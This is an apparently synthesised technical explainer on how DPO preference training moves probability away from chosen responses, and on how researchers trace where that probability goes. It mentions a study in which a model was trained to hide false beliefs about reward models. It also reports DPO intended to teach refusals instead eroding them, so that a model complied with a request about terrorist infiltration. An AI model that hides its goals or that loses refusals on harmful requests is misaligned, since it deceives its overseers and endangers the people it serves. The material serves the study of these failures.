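| The rejected token | 0.05 | +1.715 | Loses |
| The other unlikely token | 0.05 | +0.715 | Loses |

This is the squeezing effect, here as one term in a much larger sum. When the two distributions are equal, the coefficient is negative under the same condition that determined which words gained probability in the weather example.

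A 200-token response compared with a 200-token rejected response has 40,000 such terms, and comparing it with a chosen response of the same length adds another 40,000. Nearly all the inner products between embeddings seem to be positive in current models, so the outcome depends largely on the signs of the coefficients. Razin and colleagues found that the corresponding coefficients for the chosen response are mostly positive. They could not say which sign is typical for an arbitrary response, because that depends on the model's next-token distributions at every position. A response that uses the model's most likely token at one position and a less likely token at the next has terms of both signs.

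One can still evaluate the formula for a particular response, but it gives no general description of the responses that gain probability. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for future work which responses gain most and whether the shift is harmless.

### Telling dispersion from concentration

Dispersion and squeezing can describe the same shift in probability, because a model's likeliest response is usually absent from the data. Even if a model gave its top token a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 positions, it would write that exact response less than once in a billion samples, so a preference dataset would almost never contain it. When that response gains probability, the gain is both dispersion to an unseen response and squeezing into the likeliest one.

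The size of the gain doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because DPO frees the same amount of probability in both cases in the example below. With even dispersion, the probability of every unseen response grows by the same factor. This happens when each response has its own logit, and also at the optimum that Guo and colleagues derive with the full regulariser.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Likeliest output (unseen) | Unlikely unseen output |
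|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Even dispersion | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.763 | 0.127 |
| Concentration | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

Even under dispersion, the most likely output receives 86% of the freed probability, because it already had a high probability. The unlikely output better distinguishes dispersion from concentration, since its probability grows by 27% under dispersion and shrinks by 30% under concentration.

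To test this in a real model, one would rank the possible next tokens before DPO at points the model reaches in its own writing, leaving out those that the pair uses there, and then compare their log-ratios after DPO. If the gains are even or random, the average log-ratio will be about the same at every rank. Under squeezing, it will be highest for the tokens that started at the top, and unlikely tokens will lose probability. If the log-ratios instead track each token's alignment with the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings, the geometry determines where the probability goes.

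The existing evidence suggests that displaced probability neither spreads evenly over other responses nor concentrates on the most likely token. Random sentences lost probability in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, which a uniform spread would not predict. Other spellings of "Yes" gained probability in Razin and colleagues' runs with Llama-3-8B, so the increase was not limited to the most likely token.

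## How can the redistribution be traced in a real model?

Ren points out that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ strings of length $L$, far too many to observe. Researchers can instead compare every possible next token at a given point, score a list of whole responses, or sample what the model writes. They can also use gradients to predict how an update will change the probability of a particular response.

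### Comparing every token at a fixed prefix

One can give the model the same prefix (a prompt plus the start of a response) before and after DPO, and subtract the old probability of every possible next token from the new one. The changes sum to zero, so the gains account for all the probability that other tokens lost at that prefix. The table gives invented figures for the first token of an answer to a dangerous request.

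| Opening token | Before | After | Change in probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 | 0.49 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| Sure | 0.15 | 0.38 | +0.23 | +0.93 |
| Here | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.08 | +1.10 |
| Step | 0.00001 | 0.002 | +0.002 | +5.30 |
| All others | 0.00999 | 0.008 | −0.002 | −0.22 |

Ranking the tokens by both change in probability and log-ratio is useful. Changes in probability show where the mass went. "Sure" ranks first by this measure because it gained most of the probability that "I" lost. "Step" ranks first by log-ratio, with a 200-fold rise, although the model still opens with it only once in 500 responses. Log-ratios are better for testing an explanation such as Razin and colleagues' theorem, which predicts changes in log-probability, and they can reveal a token early in its rise.

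*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-ratio ranking to a large body of text. With its suggested settings, the method finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in those lists. Within one prefix, ranking tokens by logit increase gives the same order as ranking them by log-ratio, because the log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit. But a token's logit can rise without its probability rising, as with "cloudy" in the weather example, so anyone tracing displaced mass should work with probabilities too.

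Researchers tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, and then to hide them. Top-ranked tokens such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointed to about a third of the beliefs. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text as prefixes, colour words appeared, which pointed to a belief about Spanish answers. The choice of prefixes matters just as much for DPO. A shift that happens only after dangerous requests may not show up on ordinary web text, so the prefixes should include such requests, followed by the openings of responses from the training pairs and from the model itself.

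One can find the positions that matter most by sampling responses from the trained model and computing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. The sum of these values over a response, averaged over samples, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses this sum to measure change without having to label the samples.

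However, the comparison covers only one token at a time. If "Sure" gains probability, the model may go on to comply, or it may continue with "Sure, but I can't help with that part".

### Scoring a fixed set of probes

To follow whole responses, researchers can write a list of them in advance and score each one under the model before and after DPO. A useful list includes the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and malformed text. Ren and Sutherland used such a list in their experiments. Comparing the scores shows how far an update's effect spreads from the training pair to similar and dissimilar text. Because the list stays the same, researchers can also track each response throughout training.

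Tracking each chosen response individually is better than keeping only averages, because an average could fall at the same rate whether the same responses lost probability in every pass or different ones did each time. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with SquareDPO, a variant that regularises a response more strongly as it loses probability.

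A list of probe responses can't show gains by responses that aren't on it. Anthropic raises the same objection to human-written safety tests in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), because they cover only risks that people have already thought of. If every probe loses probability, other responses must have gained it, but the scores don't show which ones.

The probes also account for almost none of the model's probability mass, as would any handful of long responses. To connect their scores to behaviour, one has to assume that each probe's probability rises and falls with that of a large class of similar responses.

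### The measurements in *Gradient-Gated DPO*

The most detailed use of probes to compare losses is in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where Inoussa Mouiche and Abderaouf Bahi propose a variant called Gate-DPO. They trained a fine-tuned Pythia-410M on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH for five passes, with $\beta=0.1$. They then scored a fixed set of responses under the trained model and the reference model. Their Appendix E sorts the responses into three groups:

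- The preferred group contains the chosen response and variants of it, such as a paraphrase and a reformatted version.
- The rejected group contains the rejected response and the same two kinds of variant.
- The unrelated group contains answers to other prompts, a random English sentence, the words of a response in shuffled order and a string of random words. For a question about horseshoes, one of these probes is a remark about chicken stock.

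The results give the average log-ratio for the preferred and unrelated groups and, for the margin, the average change on the original pairs. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 nats, rejected responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by 27.55, while that of the most likely output (the argmax) rose by 5.85.

By the appendix's formula, −11.90 should be an average over the chosen responses and their variants, but the reported numbers don't quite fit that definition. The reported change in margin, 14.45, is exactly the difference between −11.90 and −26.35, and the same holds to within rounding for nearly every loss tested. So the chosen and rejected figures probably cover only the original responses.

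More importantly, the appendix doesn't define the argmax, the only quantity that rose. If it follows Ren and Sutherland's greedy score, which picks the top tokens again at every measurement, the rise of 5.85 shows only that the distributions became more peaked. *Stable Preference Optimization* avoids this ambiguity by fixing its high-probability output before training.

Mouiche and Bahi also say that DPO suppressed "the remainder of the distribution" by 24.76, again without a definition. The figure must be an average log-ratio over some set of responses. If the total probability of all other responses had fallen by 24.76 nats, it would be no more than about $2\times10^{-11}$, and the model would give practically the same answer every time. The set also can't be the whole unrelated group, whose average is −27.55.

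The changes in log probability look large, but they are a poor measure of how much probability mass moved. A long response is so unlikely to begin with that even a fall of 27.55 nats frees almost no mass.

Response length also affects the figures, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A fall of 27.55 nats is 0.28 nats per token for a 100-token response and 1.4 for a 20-token one. Without the lengths, we can't tell whether unrelated responses changed more per token than chosen ones.

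Dividing a response's log-probability by its length, as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* does, makes responses of different lengths comparable but can hide a large change on a few tokens. A drop of half a nat on the opening token is enough to change how often a model refuses, yet it lowers the average over 200 tokens by only 0.0025 nats. It is safer to report the sum, the average per token and the change on the first few tokens.

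### How the losses compare

Mouiche and Bahi ran the same measurements on several alternatives to DPO. One keeps the DPO loss but first applies Ren and Sutherland's extended fine-tuning, which trains on both the chosen and the rejected responses. IPO gives the margin a finite target. Cal-DPO sets a target for each response as well as for the margin between them, by adding penalties that pull the chosen response's log-ratio toward $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one's toward $-1/(2\beta)$ (+5 and −5 nats here).

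The other two multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight below one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the same weight for all pairs, either fixed or on a schedule. Gate-DPO computes a weight for each pair from how likely the rejected response currently is:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s-0.10)}}$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. If $s$ is 0.15, the weight is 0.92 and training is close to ordinary DPO. If $s$ is 0.05, the weight falls to 0.08 and training nearly stops pushing down the rejected response. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities as $s$ and lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.005, which keeps the weight above 0.43.

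The table gives the changes in nats.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | +8.86 | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (mean) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
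| Gate-DPO (tenth percentile) | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

(The row for extended fine-tuning contains an error or mixes two measurements, since its chosen and rejected figures differ by 11.06.)

The most informative comparison is between IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO, because both widened the margin by 8.48 nats. IPO lowered the log-probability of unrelated responses by 7.82 nats and that of chosen responses by about 1, while Gate-DPO lowered that of unrelated responses by 1.42 and raised that of chosen ones. So two runs can separate the pairs equally well and still change the probabilities of other responses by different amounts. For a single pair, DPO and IPO both follow the gradient of the margin. Gate-DPO weights the two responses unequally, which changes the direction of the step as well as its size.

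Mouiche and Bahi regard a figure close to zero for unrelated responses as healthier, but the data don't settle whether it is. Shuffled words and remarks about chicken stock are bad answers to a question about horseshoes, so making them less likely does the model no harm. A large fall does suggest that the update affected responses very different from the preference pair. However, good answers outside the list may have gained or lost probability, and the table doesn't measure that.

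The effect also varies a lot. In a separate test of the threshold, with the same stated number of pairs and passes, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by only 4.84 nats. The paper doesn't explain the difference. On LLaMA-7B, DPO lowered it by 0.06 nats on Anthropic-HH and raised it by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback.

### Counting classes in samples

Researchers can trace the redistribution by sampling responses to the same prompts from the model before and after DPO, sorting them into classes such as refusals, harmful answers and gibberish, and comparing the frequencies. Each class appears in proportion to its probability, so sampling detects mass wherever it moves.

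Suppose DPO raises one class from 0.1% of outputs to 1%. In a thousand samples from each model, we would expect about 1 member of the class before DPO and about 10 after. The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals for the two frequencies and for the growth factor, assuming counts of 1 and 10.

| Samples per model | Hits before and after | Frequency before | Frequency after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
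| 1,000 | 1 and 10 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.48% to 1.8% | 1.4 to 430 |
| 10,000 | 10 and 100 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 0.81% to 1.2% | 5 to 21 |
| 100,000 | 100 and 1,000 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 0.94% to 1.06% | 8 to 12 |

A thousand samples can suggest that the class grew, but they are too few to estimate by how much. There is also a 37% chance that the sample from the reference model contains no hits. Finding none would rule out frequencies above about 0.3%, but it would not show that the behaviour was new. Reichherzer and colleagues had this difficulty with Qwen3-8B and a version they had fine-tuned to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. Two thousand samples from each model usually contained no insecure code, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand samples in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made it rarer.

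The relative error of an estimated frequency is about one over the square root of the number of hits, so 100 hits give an error of about 10%. In the example, 100 hits take 100,000 samples from the reference model and 10,000 from the trained one. It makes sense to draw more samples from whichever model produces the class less often.

These intervals assume independent samples and correct labels. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts carry less information than one response to each of 1,000, because a class may appear in responses to only a few prompts. Resampling whole prompts gives more realistic intervals. Labelling errors matter most when the class is rare. If a classifier wrongly adds 0.5% of other responses to the class, true frequencies of 0.1% and 1% are measured as about 0.6% and 1.5%, so a tenfold rise looks like a 2.5-fold rise.

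Someone also has to choose the classes, and a language model can help by comparing the two sets of samples and describing how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that this works about as well as a method that uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The language model's descriptions also tended to be more abstract. Such descriptions are good for suggesting classes, but someone still has to count how often each class appears in fresh samples.

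Tracing the redistribution requires samples from the model both before and after DPO. Mouiche and Bahi show a few completions from their small Pythia models, including one where the DPO model describes the sea by repeating "flat" more than 50 times. Some of the displaced probability may have gone to repetition like this, but we can't tell, because they show no completions from before DPO and say that models trained with either loss often fall into loops at this scale.

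Sampling settings can also change the result. Mouiche and Bahi used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Both settings favour tokens that are already likely, so the resulting frequencies differ from the probabilities that the log-ratios describe. Sampling at a temperature of 1 and keeping every token avoids this distortion.

### Finding the responses that gained

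The next step is to score each of the trained model's samples under both models and read the ones with the highest log-ratios. Because the samples are drawn in proportion to their probability under the trained model, the share of samples with high log-ratios estimates how much probability mass is on responses that became much more likely. If 8% of the samples have a log-ratio above 5, then about 8% of the model's output consists of responses that are at least 148 times as likely as before.

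A positive log-ratio on its own means little, because the average log-ratio over a trained model's own samples can't be negative. It is more useful to compare classes of responses with each other, and to compare responses of similar length within each class. The log-ratios of individual tokens then show whether a response gained probability at its opening or through many small changes of wording.

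The same scores can estimate how common a class $C$ was before DPO:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\mathbf{1}[y\in C]\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If 10 of 1,000 samples from the trained model belong to the class and their probability ratios average 0.1, the estimated rate for the reference model is 0.1%, and no samples from that model are needed. This method, called importance sampling, is unreliable for long responses. The ratios can vary so widely that one sample dominates the average, and members of the class that the trained model no longer writes are missing from it. Reichherzer and colleagues saw both problems when they estimated how often models wrote insecure functions. In two cases, their sample contained none of the insecure programs that the target model wrote. One estimate was about a hundredth of the directly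 measured rate, and the other was 11 times too high.

When a class is too rare to find, one can exaggerate the change that training made. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes this in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. For DPO, one would sample each token from

$$\log p_k=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+k\left(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)-\log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $k$ to 0 gives the reference model and 1 gives the trained model, while higher values continue in the same direction. If one choice between two tokens decides whether a response belongs to the class, a rise from 0.1% to 1% continues to about 9% at $k=2$ and 51% at $k=3$. A few dozen samples would then be enough to find it.

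A frequency measured at $k=3$ still has to be converted to the frequency in the trained model. Reichherzer and colleagues' ALE method measures a behaviour where amplification has made it common. It uses the token probabilities of those samples to estimate how the log frequency changes with $k$, then extends a straight line back to the real models. With 1,024 labelled samples per batch, plus an unlabelled scan, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts. The tests covered only short pieces of code and fine-tuned versions of a single model. The true relationship can also curve, and one estimate was about an eighth of the direct count.

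### Predicting gains from gradients

Gradients can show which training pair caused a change, while samples and scores show only what changed. The first-order formula behind Jian and colleagues' theorem predicts that a small DPO step on a pair will raise the probability of a candidate response $y$ if the inner product $\langle g_y,\;g_+-g_-\rangle$ is positive, where $g_y$, $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients for the candidate, chosen and rejected responses. For the chosen response itself, the inner product is $\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$, so the step lowers its probability if $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ is greater than $\|g_+\|^2$.

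Yang and colleagues measured these overlaps for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. DPO would lower the chosen response only where the overlap also exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$, and they don't report how often it does. In 81.7% of pairs, the overlap was smaller than $\|g_-\|^2$, so a step on the pair would lower the rejected response as intended. In nearly all the rest, the step would raise the rejected response and raise the chosen response even more.

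The formula also shows why putting a small weight $w$ on the rejected response helps the chosen one. Mouiche and Bahi derive for Gate-DPO that the overlap term becomes $w\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$, so with a smaller $w$ this term cancels less of the increase in the chosen response's probability.

Gradients take a lot of storage because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, that is 16 gigabytes per response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to study models that refuse harmless requests. It keeps the problem manageable by analyzing only the first token and approximating the calculation.

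Razin and colleagues propose a predictor that takes less compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along each response to get $H_+$ and $H_-$, then compute $\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\|H_+\|^2$. The score resembles the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but it needs no gradients. A high score means that training on the pair is likely to lower the probability of its chosen response, but it doesn't identify which other responses gain probability.

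Taking a single small DPO step and scoring the candidates again avoids storing a gradient for every candidate. The changes in score approximate the same inner products, and at any prefix one step gives them for the whole vocabulary. The step has to be large enough for the changes to exceed rounding error but small enough for the approximation to hold.

Either way, the prediction applies to plain gradient descent from one set of weights, and the gradients change during training. In OLMo-1B, for instance, the early gain of "Yes" had almost vanished by step 25. A prediction made from the starting weights could therefore be wrong about the finished model even if it is right about the first few steps, so one has to recompute it at several points in the run.

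## Are the outputs that gain better or worse than the rejected ones?

An output that gains probability can be worse than the chosen response and still better than the rejected one, so a fall in the chosen response's probability does not show that the model got worse. In at least one experiment, though, many of the outputs that gained probability were worse than both.

### When both responses are refusals

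Razin and colleagues also trained a second chat model, Gemma-2B-IT, in the experiment where DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

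Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell too, from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse, without trying to preserve helpfulness, which makes the drop more striking than the usual trade-off between refusal and helpfulness.

The labels rank any refusal above any compliant answer. At least 70% of prompts had two refusals in their pair, so for these prompts a compliant answer is worse than the rejected response by the dataset's standard. Since Llama refused only 33.4% of the training prompts after DPO, it must have given a non-refusal on more than a third of all training prompts even though both responses in the pair were refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* repeats an example in which Gemma-2B-IT refused before DPO to explain how a terrorist organisation could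 infiltrate a government agency, but complied afterwards.

Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals does not explain them. Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals. The refusal rate dropped in both cases. The first drop is expected if probability leaves refusals as a class. The second is harder to explain that way, because lowering the probability of two compliant answers should shift some probability to refusals. The chosen responses in those pairs were compliant, which may have encouraged compliance on other prompts.

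They tried three remedies:

- Adding a supervised term to the loss, which pushes up the chosen response directly, prevented the drop.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell as it had with the full dataset.
- Training on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a range of models and had human labels, raised the probability of the chosen responses and avoided the problem.

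Shorter training alone cannot explain why filtering worked, since it would have left refusal rates near their starting values. But filtering changed more than how similar the two answers in each pair were. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores, so the filter also favoured pairs that show the intended contrast.

### Mathematics

A maths problem usually has one correct answer, and every rejected solution gets it wrong. If we grade only the final answer, no output can be worse than the rejected response, so the result depends on whether the freed probability goes to correct solutions or to other wrong ones.

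In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own solutions to school-level maths problems (GSM8K), competition-level maths problems (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). They paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after one round of training.

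| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

The added term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen solution, divided by its length, so the loss falls when the chosen solution becomes more likely.

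On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, yet accuracy rose by about six points, so some correct solutions outside the training pairs must have gained probability. But DPO did worse than fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, and applying DPO after that fine-tuning removed half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On MATH, applying DPO after fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 10.5%, which is below the model's accuracy before either step. With 5,000 test problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about half a point, so this drop is too large to be sampling noise.

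Likelihood displacement cannot explain all of this. In the MATH and ARC runs, the log-probability of the chosen solutions barely rose under plain DPO but did not fall, and MATH accuracy still did not improve. Probability can move from the rejected solutions to other wrong solutions even if the probability of the chosen ones doesn't drop.

The NLL term kept the chosen solutions' probability rising and gave the best result on all three tests. Four rounds of training with it, with new pairs sampled each round, raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. Pang and colleagues caution that their training solutions came mostly from the model itself, and that they don't know whether the term is needed when solutions come from elsewhere. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which trains models to solve problems using code, reports a case where an NLL term raised the likelihoods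 but made performance worse.

Several papers suggest that DPO can harm correct solutions because they share steps with incorrect ones. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that because maths labels are certain, DPO drives the probability of incorrect solutions toward zero, which damages the many tokens they share with correct ones. *MDPO* (2025) observes that incorrect solutions often begin with correct steps and suggests that DPO may make those steps less likely.

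This can't happen directly while the two solutions are identical word for word. Their shared opening contributes the same log-probability to both, so it cancels from the margin and gets no direct gradient. Correct steps are at risk only after the solutions diverge, or where training on other text affects them through shared weights. For example, *ChainPrune* (2026) shows two solutions that use different words but rewrite the same equation, apply the same exponent rules and solve the same quadratic. In its experiments, training models to prefer shorter reasoning made their reasoning worse under both DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. The paper attributes this to the tendency of the two responses' probabilities to rise and fall together.

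### Repetition and incoherence

Ren and Sutherland suggest that their analysis of fine-tuning may explain why some models keep repeating simple phrases. This is plausible because once a passage has repeated itself, the most likely next token is often another repetition, so a model that gives more probability to its most likely tokens could get stuck in a loop. But the explanation remains a conjecture, and measurements of repetition after DPO are mixed.

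*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) put Qwen3-4B Instruct through repeated cycles of DPO that strengthened a trait called "bliss". By the fourth cycle, the model's sentences had become much shorter and more repetitive, though still roughly grammatical. Coherence scores from a language model judge showed only a limited drop. An evaluation that relies on such a judge could therefore miss this kind of damage, but counting characters per sentence catches it.

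However, the same paper reports larger drops in coherence with methods that use no rejected responses. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which in one case produced a model that mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. Pushing down rejected responses cannot have caused these drops, and repeated training toward a narrow style seems to be enough to cause them.

DPO can also remove repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) used it on three kinds of prompt that had made a deployed model repeat itself. The repetition rate fell from 60% to 2% on one kind, from 45% to zero on another and from between 13% and 30% to zero on the third. The tests had only 25 to 30 cases each, and the rates measure repetition alone, so the replacement text could be good or bad. Still, the results show that DPO doesn't shift probability toward repetition on every dataset.

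After DPO, Xu and colleagues' Code Llama wrote meaningless snippets that were worse, in the ordinary sense, than a typical rejected program, although a test that counts only solved problems would score both at zero.

### Length

The best-measured change in style after DPO is length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue from Anthropic-HH and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of the responses in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

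Probability moved to answers longer than most of the chosen responses and most of the rejected ones. A small shift at a few positions could have this effect. For example, a model that stops after each sentence with probability 1/4 writes four sentences on average. If DPO lowers that probability to 1/8, the average doubles to eight.

Park and colleagues trace the extra length to the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the DPO models' answers. They conclude that the models exploit a bias toward length that appears only outside the training distribution.

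Length and implicit reward would be somewhat correlated even if the model had learned no preference for longer answers. The average log-ratio over a model's own samples can't be negative at any position, and longer answers have more positions to sum over, so their implicit rewards tend to be higher. The correlation alone doesn't explain why the answers grew.

To test whether the extra length was useful, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, which gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is shorter. The penalty brought the answers close to their original length. At the same $\beta$, it slightly raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses for dialogue and slightly lowered it for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so the extra text apparently added little. Among models whose answers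 had the same average length, those trained with the penalty and a lower $\beta$ had win rates up to 15 to 20 points higher than those trained without it.

In the dialogue run, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass over the data), and the win rate peaked there. After that, the answers kept growing and the model moved further from the reference without getting better. With the length penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher, while the answers were almost half as long and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

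*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern. It uses a different correction to the loss, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* (2026) still lists verbosity among DPO's known problems, separately from likelihood displacement.

A large fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't seem to mean that the model will write longer answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared the likelihood of chosen responses with the length of the trained models' outputs and found no significant linear relationship. The correlation was −0.11 for a model with 7 billion parameters and +0.20 for one with 35 billion.

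### Some displacement can help

Shi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that displacement can be useful. They trained Cohere's two Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, trying six values of the main coefficient for each loss. They then used a reward model to estimate how often the trained models' answers to 433 prompts were better than those of other chatbots.

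Quality peaked at intermediate values of both the likelihood of chosen responses and their margin over rejected ones. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and quality with typical errors about 25% smaller than a straight line's. Rafailov and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall in quality in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues' results extend it to 35 billion.

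The researchers attribute the improvement to diversity. Models that gave lower likelihood to the chosen responses used a wider range of phrases across prompts, and early in training these models also tended to give better answers. The researchers suggest that such models generalise better because they are less tied to the exact wording of the training data. But the evidence is a correlation across training runs, and the coefficient that controls how far likelihood falls also controls how much everything else about the model changes, so diversity may not be the cause of the improvement.

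They recommend watching two signs that displacement has gone too far, both measured on the model's ten most likely next tokens. One is the entropy of these tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one dominates. The other is their total probability. The made-up example below uses three tokens instead of ten and gives the entropy in bits, after rescaling the three probabilities to sum to one.

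| | Chosen response's token | Second token | Third token | Total of the three | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Moderate displacement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Concentration on another token | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Spread beyond the top tokens | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.53 |

With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose (second row) and then fell (third row). Quality often began to decline when entropy did. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell (last row). The model then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages partway through an answer.

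These signs show how probability moves, but not whether the outputs that gain it are worse. The sign in the third row is harmless if the second token is a synonym of the chosen one. Shi and colleagues infer that the tokens that take over late in training are irrelevant or nonsensical, and the fall in quality supports that inference. But entropy would also fall if a model became more confident in correct answers, so developers would still need to read some outputs before stopping a run.

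### The case for concentrating on the likeliest output

Concentration may help explain why DPO works well. Suppose that pushing down rejected responses moves probability to the outputs that were already most likely, as the squeezing effect implies. If those outputs are better than the model's typical sample, the model's answers will improve, even if the chosen responses are mediocre and lose probability.

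Pang and colleagues' results can be used to check the second assumption. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem from the original Llama-2-70B-Chat and took the most common final answer. This raised accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7% on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 18.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 82.9% on ARC-Challenge. A model that moved its probability to its own most common answers would therefore improve on all three without learning anything new about the problems.

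But the most common answer can differ from the one in the most likely output, because many individually unlikely solutions can lead to the same answer. The single-answer scores for GSM8K came from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. If DPO only raised the probability of tokens that were already the most likely, greedy decoding would produce the same text and the score wouldn't change. DPO's six-point gain on GSM8K must therefore have come from something else. Concentrating probability on those tokens could still improve a model used with random sampling, where unlikely tokens do appear.

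Another problem with the argument is that if concentration alone made outputs better, developers could improve a model by pushing down any unlikely text, without preference labels. The argument also requires the displaced probability to go to the most likely kind of output. In the refusal experiment, refusals lost probability even though they were initially the most likely kind of response and the right one.

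### What separates harmless cases from harmful ones

The most direct evidence concerns the similarity of the two responses in each pair. Razin and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by CHES score, a measure of this similarity, and ran DPO three times on each subset of 512 pairs. The chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of word or character changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses. Neither did the similarity of the two responses' final embeddings.

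When the two responses in a pair are similar, the preferred one is more likely to lose probability, but whether this does harm depends on the model's alternatives. If both responses are refusals, the main alternative is to comply. If both are polite answers to an ordinary question, most of the alternatives are probably polite answers too. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following and infer that displacement there may often be benign.

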